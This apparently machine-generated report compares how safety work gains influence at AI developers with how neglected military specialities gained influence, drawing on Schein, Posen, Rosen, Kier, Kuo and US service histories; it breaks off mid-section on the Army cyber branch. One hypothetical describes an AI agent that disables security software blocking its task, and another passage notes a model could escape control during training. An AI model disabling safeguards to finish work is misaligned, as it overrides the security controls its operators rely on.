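# How organisational culture and product focus shape safety practice at AI developers

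## Safety work inside an AI company and what can shape its influence

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are companies that train and sell the most capable general AI models, which can write text and computer code and operate other software. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies employ people to find out how their systems could cause harm and to prevent it. This safety work consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, training them to behave safely, securing and monitoring them, and advising on whether to train or release them.

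People who do safety work inside an AI company mostly advise managers who are also responsible for revenue, deadlines and the company's competitive position. Safety work influences a decision when it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model, redesigning it, refusing to build it, or moving staff or money. How often that happens might depend on three features of the company: the product it relies on, the professional cultures of its staff, and whether anyone senior argues for safety.

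### From plan to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six overlapping stages: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, post-training, integration, release, and monitoring after release. Before the first stage, the developer plans the work by deciding how large a model to train, running small experiments and reserving computer chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company has made large commitments before it has a model to test.

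Safety staff can already do much at this point. They can list the ways in which the planned model might cause harm, decide which test results would call for stronger safeguards, and start building the safeguards that take longest. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that most of the work belongs here. Robust protection against the theft of a model takes a long time to build, and work that staff finish well before release escapes the pressure to compromise on safety in order to meet a deadline. (Their paper is a proposal from the non-profit SaferAI, modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It does not describe what AI developers actually do.)

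During data collection, staff can filter out material that contains dangerous knowledge. Pre-training then gives the model a broad base of information by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. Post-training adapts the model to a purpose, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Much safety work at this stage resembles other training, in that staff teach the model to refuse certain requests, test it, and train it again. Testers known as red teams try to provoke harmful behaviour. Campos and colleagues point out that, unlike an aircraft, which becomes dangerous once it flies, a model could in principle escape its developer's control while still in training, so testing cannot wait until the end.

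Integration turns the model into a system that customers can use. ChatGPT, for example, joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other components, which may include filters that block harmful requests or answers. The developer then decides whether to release the system. Many developers base this decision on a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

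Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft a Risk Report on the models in use every three to six months, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body, of their decisions. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page, the trust has also had the power to request outside review of the reports and to approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, which top management can approve or reject.

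Safety work continues after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's tools for monitoring a model in use, along with a plan for responding to incidents. Some developers deliberately rely on this stage through iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening its safeguards in response. A developer may also use a model internally without offering it to customers, and outsiders know least about that kind of use.

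The staff who carry a model through these stages usually work in different departments. Research teams devise training methods and build the models. Product teams turn models into paid services, security teams protect the company's computers and the models stored on them, and policy teams deal with governments and rules for users. Safety work may itself be split among several teams. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, lists Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment (research on controlling future, far more capable models) and Policy Research as teams that the Preparedness team could call on.

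Where a company places its safety staff affects what they can do. Under embedded safety, they belong to the research or product teams whose work they check. They are likely to hear about plans early, but the manager who assesses their performance may also be responsible for meeting the project's deadline. An independent safety authority is a unit with its own budget and reporting line that can stop work without the project leaders' consent.

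### Organisational culture and safety culture

Published procedures make up much of what outsiders can see of these companies, but they are a poor guide to what happens in meetings. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) counted charters, formal descriptions of how an organisation works and organisation charts among the surface features of a culture, which are easy to observe but hard to interpret. His article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* formally defines organisational culture at a deeper level, as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while coping with the outside world and holding itself together, and that has worked well enough for the group to teach it to newcomers as the correct way to think. More loosely, organisational culture is the shared assumptions, values and habits by which members judge what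 is normal, important and rewarded.

Schein separated three levels of organisational culture. Visible practices, which he called artifacts, include everything a newcomer would see or hear, such as offices, dress, rituals and stories. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI companies could learn from past disasters, gives the example of Facebook, now Meta, whose chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Stated values are what members say they believe, such as Facebook's early motto, "Move fast and break things". These values can differ from conduct. Schein showed that the computer maker Hewlett-Packard praised consensus and teamwork, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

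The third level consists of unspoken assumptions that members take so much for granted that they cannot imagine acting on any others. For example, someone at a software firm might propose releasing unfinished features and fixing them when users complain. Colleagues doubt the idea, try it, and find that it works. Ten years later, nobody at the firm regards it as a choice, and a new engineer who asks for two months of testing seems slow to the others. According to Schein, assumptions generally form through repeated success like this, and people resist challenges to them because being challenged makes them anxious.

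Schein also warned against guessing the assumptions from the surface, since observers tend to project their own reactions. Kroll and colleagues come close to doing this when they read the name of the conference room as a sign that Facebook ranked problems with its products below revenue and growth, since the name could be a joke. Their better evidence is the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about harm to teenage girls. Schein recommended talking to insiders, or living in the group long enough for its habits to make sense.

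People also bring a professional culture, meaning the assumptions, standards and loyalties of their occupation, such as research, product engineering, security or policy. Schein's example is engineering, where designing something unsafe on purpose is unthinkable. A single AI developer therefore has several professional cultures, and their members may disagree about whether a good week's work is a new result, a feature released to users, or an attack that failed.

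The term safety culture came from the nuclear industry, where an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in its 1986 report on the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. People used the term for some years without agreeing on its meaning before the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under this definition, an organisation has a safety culture if its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive "the attention warranted by their significance", as an overriding priority. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it described tangible signs to look for, such as a written policy that puts safety ahead of production schedules where necessary, and independent units that monitor safety and report to senior management.

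The IAEA's definition describes an ideal, so an organisation can fail to have a safety culture. To compare companies, it helps to use the term neutrally, for the part of an organisation's culture that governs how its members notice and report danger and weigh it against other aims. In that sense, every AI developer has a safety culture, good or bad. Kroll and colleagues, following the scholar Susan Silbey, caution against treating culture as an operating system that managers can install. A good culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but the junior's decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that such decisions will sometimes lose it money.

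### How a warning becomes a decision

Safety work influences a company in four steps: somebody notices a danger, they report it to decision-makers, the decision-makers weigh it, and the company acts on it. In a hypothetical example, a company is three weeks from releasing an AI agent that manages customers' computer systems. When a task is difficult, the agent sometimes turns off security software that is in its way.

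Safety work can fail at the outset if nobody notices a problem. For example, testers might receive the finished version late and have time only for short, easy tasks in which the agent never meets an obstacle, so the results look clean. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of testing in its governance framework, which treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do in real use.

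Suppose instead that a tester sees the behaviour in two runs out of 400. She tells her manager, who has promised a punctual launch. The manager writes "rare edge cases, fix under way", and the summary for the executives doesn't mention the problem at all. Campos and colleagues describe how people at each level of management have reason to pass good news upwards, until those at the top receive only a small fraction of the information they need to judge the risk.

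A safety finding can also reach the launch meeting intact but get less thought than it deserves. The head of product may have a slide showing the sales that a month's delay would cost, while nobody can put a comparable figure on the danger and nobody present has a job that depends on pressing the point. The meeting may then give the danger only five minutes. A decision to launch does not by itself show that this happened, because the executives may have examined the danger carefully and concluded, correctly, that it is small. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the executives gave it too little thought.

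Finally, the executives may take the warning seriously and order a restriction on the agent's access to security settings. But the engineers who would have to build it are busy with the launch, so the agent is released on Monday with the restriction still on a list of planned improvements. Kroll and colleagues distinguish permission to raise a concern from the power to avoid the outcome, which depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. They also argue that in many well-known disasters people knew of the hazards in advance and their organisations did not act. If so, safety work is more likely to fail at these later steps than at the discovery of the hazard.

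Launch delays can overstate or understate the influence of safety work. If a launch slips by a month because a data centre is not ready, safety work has not influenced the date, even if testers use the extra time. Influence can also be hard to see when a launch goes ahead on time, for example because a safety researcher persuaded the training team a year earlier to penalise an unsafe behaviour.

### Proposed causes and rival explanations

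The core product is the product line that brings in most of a firm's revenue or users and gets staff and money first. The proposal is that safety work succeeds where it helps this product, for instance by supplying a filter that business customers want, and fails where it delays the product. Anthropic writes that work on its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Professional culture would act earlier, by shaping what people recognise as a danger and whether they think it worth reporting. Senior representation means that those who make the final decision include someone whose job and career rest on safety. It would matter most when executives weigh a warning. Armed services have a parallel in their dominant branches, the specialities (bomber pilots, for example) whose members hold most senior posts.

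Competition between firms and the need for money may shape safety practice more than culture or product focus does. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company admits that this has not yet happened. It also had an interest in making this argument, which it uses to justify giving up an earlier commitment to apply safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. Even when no rival is close, a developer still has to pay for chips and staff.

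Law is a third possible explanation. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and an incident plan kept because a statute requires it tells us little about a company's culture. But law cannot be the full explanation, since OpenAI published its first safety framework in 2023, before either set of rules existed. The last alternative explanation is the character of individual leaders. In Schein's account, a group's values begin as its founders' convictions, and Campos and colleagues likewise trace risk culture to the tone top management sets.

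These explanations predict different things, at least in principle:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Core product | Under the same executives and in the same months, safety advice changes decisions about side products but not about the main one |
| Professional culture | Two teams with the same manager and product, but staff from different occupations, treat the same test result differently |
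| Senior representation | Influence rises or falls when a safety post gains or loses its place among the deciders, while product, rivals and law stay the same |
| Competition | A company delays models while it has a clear lead and stops doing so when a rival catches up, whoever holds the senior posts |
| Money | Safety staff lose ground when funds run short, even with no rival near, and recover after new investment |
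| Law | Companies with different cultures change the same practice at about the time a law takes effect, and only where it applies |
| Individual leaders | Practice changes with the chief executive, although the organisation chart and the product do not |

Real companies rarely provide such clean comparisons. A chief executive who cares about safety is also likely to create a senior safety post, and a rival's launch threatens both the core product and the next round of investment. Leadership and culture are especially hard to separate while a founder is still in charge because, according to Schein, the founder's convictions become shared assumptions if they appear to work. They are easier to tell apart after the founder leaves, when only habits that have become part of the culture should last.

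## How dominant branches shape military doctrine

Armed services replace their chiefs every few years, so historians can see which habits outlast the people who started them. Services also keep promotion lists, budgets, manuals and records of exercises, and wars occasionally test their preparations. Political scientists have used this material to study why a service prepares well for some tasks and badly for others, and what it takes to change that. Safety staff at an AI developer may be in a similar position to officers whose chiefs have never practised their speciality.

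### From senior posts to doctrine

Suppose bomber pilots hold most of the senior posts in an air force, which makes them its dominant branch. They sit on the boards that pick the next generals and tend to see talent in officers whose careers resemble their own. They also decide which aircraft to ask the government for. A general who has spent twenty years in bombers can see what a better bomber would do, but he has to rely on others to judge the value of a ground radar. Doctrine is a service's settled view of how it should fight, and it guides training, equipment and budget. The officers who write it know that their superiors regard bombing as the service's main business. After a while most exercises test bombing, and the results show that the air force is good at it. Ambitious lieutenants then apply to fly bombers, and the next generals come from among them.

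None of this requires bad faith, and the generals may be right. If bombing would decide the next war, an air force with no dominant branch would buy bombers too, so a lopsided budget is weak evidence that a dominant branch is shaping doctrine. Stronger evidence would be a service neglecting a task that the government has clearly assigned to it, or one that recent wars have shown it needs to perform.

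Carl Builder, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, collected examples of such neglect in *The Masks of War* (1989). He asked why the US Navy was ready to clear the skies over the Persian Gulf but not the mines in the water, and why the Army always prepared for war in Europe, while Korea and Vietnam caught it off guard. He answered that each service has a personality, which changes extremely slowly and matters far more than who is president or who writes the budget.

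Builder saw similar attachments inside the Army, whose branches, such as infantry, armour and field artillery, he called "guilds" of craftsmen proud of their skills. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, a study of how the Army organised its cyber forces, quotes an officer who said that branch culture is so strong that changing branches is painful. The Army turned its cavalry into the armour branch in 1950, rather than founding a new branch for the tanks that had replaced horses. The same study reports Rebecca Slayton's argument that the American military's warrior culture leads it to put fighting ahead of securing its own computers, which leaves it more exposed to attack.

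Some of Builder's examples are stronger evidence than others. The Soviet army was in Europe, so the US Army had good reason to prepare for war there, whatever its personality. The mines are better evidence because nobody doubted that the Navy had to deal with them, although it could reply that it had counted on European allies to do much of the clearing. The argument also risks being circular, because a personality that an analyst infers from a service's past conduct will always fit that conduct. To test the idea, the analyst has to say what would make a service change and what would not.

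### Who can change a service

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) draws on organisation theory to predict that a service left to itself will change little. A new doctrine upsets routines and careers, and the officers who would have to approve it rose under the old one. On this account, a dominant branch yields only when a growing foreign threat alarms political leaders, who then look more closely at their armed forces and overrule them if necessary. Politicians know little about tactics, so they need help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with them. In *Military Innovation Studies*, a review of the field, Griffin (2017) summarises Posen's view as being that the relationship between these powerful outsiders and creative insiders determines how far a service changes and in what way.

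Rosen (1991), in *Winning the Next War*, disagreed with Posen, arguing that civilians can protect or speed up a change that is already under way but do not cause it. Civilians do not control promotions, so they do not choose who will command the service in ten or twenty years. Officers can also obey an order to innovate on paper and carry on much as before. Billy Mitchell, a maverick American airman who campaigned publicly for air power, drew attention to the issue, but in Rosen's view mavericks lack legitimacy among their colleagues and often harden resistance.

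The people who bring about change in Rosen's theory, at least in peacetime, are respected senior officers. They recognise a lasting shift in the conditions of war and form a new "theory of victory", an account of how the service would win under those conditions. They then turn it into tasks that units can practise, and open a promotion pathway, a sequence of posts through which officers who master those tasks can reach the top. A survey in Small Wars Journal calls this a bottom-up theory, which is misleading, since admirals and generals do the decisive work in it. Nielsen (2010), in *An Army Transformed*, came to a similar view from the US Army's recovery after Vietnam: leaders inside the service were essential, and outside events usually left open whether and how it would change. (Nielsen was herself a lieutenant colonel.)

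In *Imagining War*, Elizabeth Kier (1997) disputed the common view that armed forces naturally prefer to attack. She argued that politicians set limits, such as how long conscripts serve, and that a service's organisational culture shapes how it responds, because culture affects what officers think possible and which solutions seem more worth considering. Two armies could therefore receive the same order and write opposite doctrines. Culture in this sense differs from a branch's self-interest, since officers may sincerely hold a belief that costs their own branch money.

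### France and Britain between the world wars

The French army entered the Second World War with a doctrine of methodical battle, in which commanders kept tight control and troops advanced in short steps behind heavy artillery fire. In Posen's account, French politicians mostly left doctrine to the generals, and without political pressure it stagnated. Kier gives the politicians a larger role. In 1928 parliament cut military service to one year, partly because the left distrusted a professional army. The officers believed that men with so little training could defend prepared positions but not carry out a fast-moving attack, so they saw a defensive doctrine as their only option.

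Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the officers really believed that one-year conscripts were useless for attack, because the generals wanted longer service and had a reason to say so whatever they privately thought. Letters and memoranda that officers wrote for one another are better evidence than anything the army told parliament. A historian testing Rosen's theory would search the same archives for a respected French general who had a rival theory of victory and younger officers to promote.

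In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes a different part of Kier's argument, the claim that French and British doctrine led to the defeat of 1940. He blames the two countries' failure to carry out their doctrine effectively. If he is right, Kier may still have explained why the French army thought as it did, but the defeat no longer proves that its thinking was bad.

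Posen's most persuasive case is British air defence. The leaders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) favoured bombers. As the German threat grew in the 1930s, ministers insisted on more fighters, and in 1940 those fighters, guided by radar, held off the German air force. A worried government had overruled a dominant branch, as Posen's theory predicts. But Rosen pointed out that before ministers intervened in 1937, the RAF had already laid the foundations of a system for warning of raids and directing its forces. When radar was ready, the RAF could easily fit it into this system.

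Posen and Rosen could both be right, about different things. The order of events shows that RAF officers began to build the system without ministers forcing them to, but not that they would have bought enough fighters to make it work. Ministers may well have been decisive in getting those fighters bought.

### Counterinsurgency in Vietnam

Counterinsurgency means defeating guerrillas largely by protecting the population and cutting the guerrillas off from its support. Andrew Krepinevich, a US Army officer, argued in *The Army in Vietnam* (1986) that his service never took this task seriously. Its generals had made their careers in the Second World War and Korea, and they shared what he called the Army Concept, the view that the Army's job was to fight other regular armies and that it should use heavy firepower to keep American casualties low. Infantry, armour and artillery officers all held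 this view, so the dominant group was wider than a single branch.

President Kennedy pressed the Army from 1961 to prepare for guerrilla war. The Army produced manuals and added courses but, according to Krepinevich, changed little about how its ordinary divisions trained. Rosen also treats the episode as a failed innovation, which he attributes to career incentives. Counterinsurgency work, such as advising South Vietnamese troops, did not help an officer get promoted. Kennedy could order the Army to value this work, but the Army's own boards selected officers for promotion.

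When American divisions arrived in Vietnam in 1965, they went after large enemy units with helicopters, artillery and air strikes, and they reported progress by counting enemy dead. The Marines put some squads into villages to live and patrol with the local militia, and Krepinevich thought the Army should have learned from this programme. Rosen recounts how an American officer insisted that the Army never lost tactically, and a North Vietnamese officer replied that this was true but irrelevant. Rosen argues that a service at war has to find a measure of success tied to its strategic aim.

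Several historians reject Krepinevich's account. Harry Summers, an Army colonel, had already argued almost the reverse in *On Strategy* (1982). He thought the Army had focused too much on guerrillas and too little on North Vietnam, whose regular army took Saigon with tanks in 1975. Dale Andrade, in *Westmoreland Was Right* (2008), argued that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, faced guerrillas and large regular units at the same time, and could not spread his men among the villages while those units threatened them. Andrew Birtle, also writing in 2008, reread a 1966 Army study known as PROVN, which critics often cite as the alternative Westmoreland ignored. He found that it also recommended using most American troops to fight the enemy's main forces. In *Westmoreland's War* (2014), Gregory Daddis showed that Westmoreland's plans had included securing and governing the villages,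 and doubted that any American strategy could have made up for the weakness of the South Vietnamese state.

These replies do more damage to Krepinevich's criticism of the Army's preference for big battles than to his point about the poor career prospects of counterinsurgency specialists. If the enemy had whole regiments in the field, that preference suited much of the war, and better counterinsurgency might not have won it. But the specialists' prospects were already poor before American divisions arrived. Even there, the Army could say that it had a larger danger to prepare for in Europe. All five writers had worked for the Army, as officers or official historians, so this was not a quarrel between the Army and outside critics.

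### Whether change is an improvement

*Dangerous Changes* (Kuo, 2022) questions the assumption that military innovation makes a service stronger. In a 2006 review of the field, Adam Grissom found that scholars in practice counted a change as an innovation only if it made a service more effective, and that hardly anyone studied changes that did harm. Posen had been more careful, and suggested calling an unchanged doctrine stable rather than stagnant, since neither change nor stability is better in itself. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the US military and reported finding none.

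Kuo's case is the British army of the 1920s and 1930s, which is usually cited as an example of stubborn resistance to change. In the familiar account, given in The National Interest's *No End of a Lesson*, trials of tank forces in the 1920s went well but led to little because the army was bound by its regimental system, a nineteenth-century arrangement for balancing the policing of the empire against war in Europe. Much of this account goes back to Basil Liddell Hart, a military writer who was not a neutral witness because he was a leading tank enthusiast.

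According to Kuo, the British army had to defend more territory with fewer resources after 1918. The empire had grown from about a fifth of the world's land before the war to a quarter, while the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years. Tank enthusiasts proposed to solve the problem with a force made up almost entirely of tanks, which they said would win battles in Europe, put down rebellions in the colonies and cost less. They claimed that one of their new divisions would be worth at least four existing ones in a great war.

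The army ran an experimental armoured force in 1927 and 1928. According to Kuo, the force failed to meet the objectives of its exercises, and the army had too little money for exercises that would have produced reliable data. Critics warned that tanks attacking without infantry and artillery would be easy targets for anti-tank weapons, and that the tanks of the day broke down too often. The army nevertheless built the idea into its organisation and doctrine.

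In the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, the British began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than their opponents. They were fighting on the open ground that tank enthusiasts had always wanted, but they still performed poorly. Kuo attributes this to armoured brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks and expected virtually no help from other troops. The German army still relied mainly on marching men, horses and railways, but it had used engines and radios to update an older method that combined tanks, infantry and artillery.

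Kuo argues that, in general, an innovation is worthwhile only if it creates more fighting power than it destroys. No service can know the right balance in advance, and he expects the worst mistakes when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Officers then fear for their service's future, interpret weak evidence favourably, and scrap proven methods before they know whether the new ones work. A service facing only one of these pressures has more time for trials and argument.

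Kuo's account conflicts with the familiar story less than it seems to, because an army can buy too few tanks and also organise them badly. But his case counts against the view of military history as a contest between blind generals and far-sighted specialists. The officers whom the enthusiasts dismissed as reactionaries had noticed a real danger, and Kuo prefers to call such people "maintainers", whose resistance can separate good ideas from merely new ones. Senior people's resistance to a speciality therefore does not show that the specialists are right.

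Even a successful innovation may bring less than its supporters hope. The Signal (2025) discusses a book by Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College, who argues that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that the advantage of having it first soon disappears. Ukraine and Russia, for example, both have drones.

### What a few cases can prove

Posen, Rosen, Kier and Kuo all draw on British forces between the wars, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four studies of different countries would be. The services they compare also differ in dozens of ways, including money, geography, enemies and individual commanders, so possible causes always outnumber cases.

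Historians can reduce the problem by choosing cases in which other things stay roughly constant. Kuo restricted his study of the desert war to the period from February 1941, when German armoured forces began to reach Libya, to November 1942, when American landings complicated the comparison. Erwin Rommel led the German side for much of that time, so his talent alone cannot explain why the British did badly at first and won later. Only the British half of the comparison directly tests Kuo's theory, because the theory makes no prediction about whether innovation helps or harms an army under milder pressure, as the German army was.

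Griffin describes Dima Adamsky's comparison of how the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel responded to the same advances in information technology. The United States developed the new weapons. The Soviet Union was the least able to keep up, but it was the first to see that they changed the character of war. Israel was the first to use them, though only for narrow battlefield purposes. If money and technical skill determined the response, the United States should also have been first to recognise the change and to use the weapons, so culture is a more plausible cause here than in a comparison of armies with different equipment.

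A few cases are enough to refute a sweeping claim. The early work of RAF officers on air defence shows that a service can begin an important change without civilian pressure. Detailed records can also show that a particular step in the mechanism occurred, such as a promotion board passing over officers from a neglected speciality. Measuring how much culture matters compared with money or threats is much harder, and Griffin complains that researchers seldom try. They tend to present their theories as complementary when they could test them against each other. Kier, for example, wrote that "culture has causal autonomy" and then qualified the claim. Griffin thinks this caution comes partly from researchers' close ties to armed forces, which want practical advice.

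A few well-known cases also cannot show how often dominant branches block good ideas. To measure that, a researcher would need a list of the proposals that senior officers rejected, both good and bad, and many of those proposals probably never reached an archive.

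## How neglected military specialities gained influence, and what carries over to AI companies

Dominant branches sometimes lose influence. In the twentieth century, the US Navy opened its top posts to aviators, and fighter pilots took over the leadership of the Air Force, which bomber pilots had created. Each change took most of an officer's career. Services publish who held which post, so historians can date these changes much more precisely than changes in beliefs.

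### Why a speciality needs a post at every rank

Rosen's *Winning the Next War* emphasises the promotion pathway because armed services fill their senior posts almost entirely from their own junior ranks. A speciality therefore needs posts at every rank and promotion boards that think well of it.

Suppose a navy has excellent posts for pilots up to the age of 35. But it expects future admirals to have commanded a ship, and it gives command only to officers who have spent their careers on ships. At 35 a good pilot has to give up either flying or the hope of becoming an admiral. Younger officers notice, and the most ambitious avoid aviation.

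Rosen's theory predicts slow change even with strong support from above. A sympathetic admiral can create the missing post or persuade the boards to reward different work, but new officers still need time to rise through the ranks. If it takes 25 years to become an admiral, the first officers to spend their whole careers in the speciality will reach the top about 25 years after the path opens.

### Aviators in the US Navy

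When the Navy opened its Bureau of Aeronautics in September 1921, it had no aircraft carrier, and its senior officers had made their careers on ships. The bureau's first chief, Rear Admiral William Moffett, had commanded a battleship. Aviators grew frustrated during the 1920s with the limits on their careers and their lack of command responsibilities, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Roaring Twenties*.

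Moffett responded in part with a new qualification, the naval aviation observer, for officers who trained to work in an aircraft without becoming pilots. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he qualified in 1922 to comply with a demand from Congress. The Naval History and Heritage Command credits the qualification with bringing more senior officers into aviation. These officers outranked the young pilots but had much less experience in the air.

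Congress then reserved command of air stations, flying schools and tactical flight units for qualified pilots, in a law of 24 June 1926 summarised in HistoryCentral's naval chronology. Either pilots or observers could command carriers and tenders (ships that serviced seaplanes). Officers from battleships and destroyers who wanted a carrier now had to retrain, and Ernest King learned to fly at 48 and William Halsey at 52. Each new carrier needed a captain who met the rule. The Navy had three carriers by the end of the 1920s and added three more in the 1930s, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*.

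Officers who had flown from the start waited a long time for senior posts. John Towers learned to fly in 1911. By December 1927 he commanded the carrier Langley, according to Defense Media Network's *Naval Aviation Through the Decades*, and in 1929 he became the bureau's assistant chief. He became its chief, and a rear admiral, in 1939, 18 years after the bureau opened and 28 years after his first lessons. King, who learned to fly late, had run the bureau before him, from 1933 to 1936. Even at the Battle of Midway in 1942, the two admirals in charge of the American carriers, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, were not aviators. The 1926 law allowed this because it covered command of individual ships but not of the forces they sailed in.

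Civilian appointments could put aviators in senior posts sooner. The same law created an assistant secretary of the Navy for aeronautics. According to *The Twenties*, an official summary of the decade, the second holder of the post was David Ingalls, the Navy's first fighter ace. He took office in 1929, ten years before Towers became chief of the bureau.

The law is evidence against Rosen's claim that civilians do not cause such changes, because Congress decided who could command a carrier, following the recommendations of a board that President Coolidge had appointed. Rosen could reply that although the law created demand for senior aviators, it would have achieved little if Moffett had not been training people to fill the posts.

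Moffett also stayed in his post for almost 12 years. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, considers such long tenures essential. He quotes an official who said it takes a year to learn a senior job, and after 18 months the holder is a lame duck. Sweeney's other examples include Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor programme for 33 years, and Bernard Schriever, who oversaw Air Force ballistic missiles for more than a decade. Sweeney, an Air Force officer, wants his service to appoint a general to lead its adoption of AI for six to ten years.

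All these examples are successes, so they cannot show how often a long tenure leads to success. A long tenure can also entrench a dominant branch. General Curtis LeMay ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers for almost nine years, and by the end of that time few people could challenge the bombers' claim on the budget.

### A separate office for Polaris

The Navy created a separate office for ballistic missiles, which was quicker than creating a promotion pathway. It set up the Special Projects Office in 1955 under Rear Admiral William Raborn to develop Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from underwater. Raborn had his own budget, could call on people from across the Navy, and did not have to work through the bureaus that normally designed ships and weapons. Some officers disliked the project because they expected it to take funds from ordinary shipbuilding. The first submarine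 armed with Polaris went on patrol in November 1960.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, in *The Polaris System Development* (1972), attributed much of this success to skilful politics. The office became famous for a computerised planning method called PERT. Sapolsky concluded that the method contributed little to building the missile, but that it persuaded outsiders the programme was well managed, so they left it alone.

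Polaris had other advantages too. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, the US government wanted missiles quickly. The Navy stood to gain because Polaris gave it a large part in nuclear deterrence, which the Air Force had dominated. Raborn's separate office protected a project that powerful people already wanted, and it might have done less for an unpopular one.

### From bomber generals to fighter generals

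For its first two decades as a separate service, the US Air Force belonged to its bomber pilots. Its most powerful part was Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, while most fighters belonged to Tactical Air Command. Worden (1998), in *Rise of the Fighter Generals*, listed the backgrounds of the people in senior staff and command posts in four different years. Counting the names on his lists gives these shares:

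| Year | Senior posts listed | Bomber background | Fighter background | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 26 (74%) | 4 (11%) | 5 (14%) |
| 1975 | 38 | 13 (34%) | 14 (37%) | 11 (29%) |
| 1982 | 27 | 5 (19%) | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) |
| 1990 | 31 | 5 (16%) | 20 (65%) | 6 (19%) |

The lists cover somewhat different posts in different years, which could explain a shift of a few percentage points but not a rise from a ninth to nearly two-thirds.

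At first the bomber generals used their influence to gain more. When LeMay led the Air Force in the early 1960s, he replaced the fighter general in charge of Tactical Air Command with a bomber general. The new commander imposed Strategic Air Command's centralised methods and got rid of a deputy who argued with him, according to *A Changing of the Guard* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006), Worden's summary of his own book.

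Then the Vietnam War gave fighter pilots the combat record that promotion boards valued. Strategic Air Command was reluctant to risk its bombers over the most heavily defended parts of North Vietnam, and fighter crews did most of the dangerous bombing there until December 1972. The fighter force had already grown because the civilian defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted forces for wars short of nuclear war. He expanded Tactical Air Command from 16 wings to 21 and later to 25, and each new wing needed a commander.

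Promotion rules also helped fighter pilots reach senior posts. In 1973 the new chief of staff, George Brown, who had commanded both bombers and fighters, told his head of personnel, a fighter general, to pick out promising officers for early promotion. Worden found that more fighter pilots than bomber pilots received early promotion in every year of the 1970s. Generals had to retire after 35 years of service, so an officer who gained a year or two early in his career had a better chance of reaching the top before then.

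Strategic Air Command had also damaged its own officers' prospects. It usually kept them for their whole careers, and its leaders often refused to let their best people leave for graduate study. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 70% of bomber generals had never worked outside the Air Force, whereas most fighter generals had worked with other services, allies or government agencies.

The growth of the fighter force may be a simpler explanation for much of the change. Between 1971 and 1982 the Air Force had, on average, four fighter pilots for every bomber pilot. Its senior posts in 1982 went to 17 fighter generals and 5 bomber generals, a slightly lower ratio. The change at the top may have followed the growth of the force after a delay, with early promotion shortening that delay.

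Worden was a fighter pilot, but he did not think the rise of fighter pilots had ended the Air Force's narrow thinking. The bomber generals had prepared for nuclear war and neglected everything else, and their successors concentrated almost as heavily on helping the Army stop Soviet tanks in Europe.

### Computer specialists in the US Army

Bomber and fighter pilots both fit a service's idea of a warrior. Computer specialists fit the US Army's idea less easily, but in 2014 the Army gave them their own branch. Erica Lonergan and Jack Snyder reconstructed how this happened in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), using interviews with officers and civilians who took part and what the founders wrote at the time.

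Most of the cyber branch's founders came from the edges of other branches, such as signals and military intelligence, and some had argued for the new branch since 2009. They had a few powerful supporters, including General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff. Infantry, armour and artillery officers hold most of the Army's top posts, so the founders set out to make computer operations look like combat. They wrote of manoeuvring in cyberspace, kept "corps" out of the branch's name because support branches used it, and drew a badge of crossed lightning bolts to resemble the infantry's crossed rifles. One officer hoped to produce "a cavalryman in cyber". The Army accepted the argument and officially classed cyber as a combat branch.

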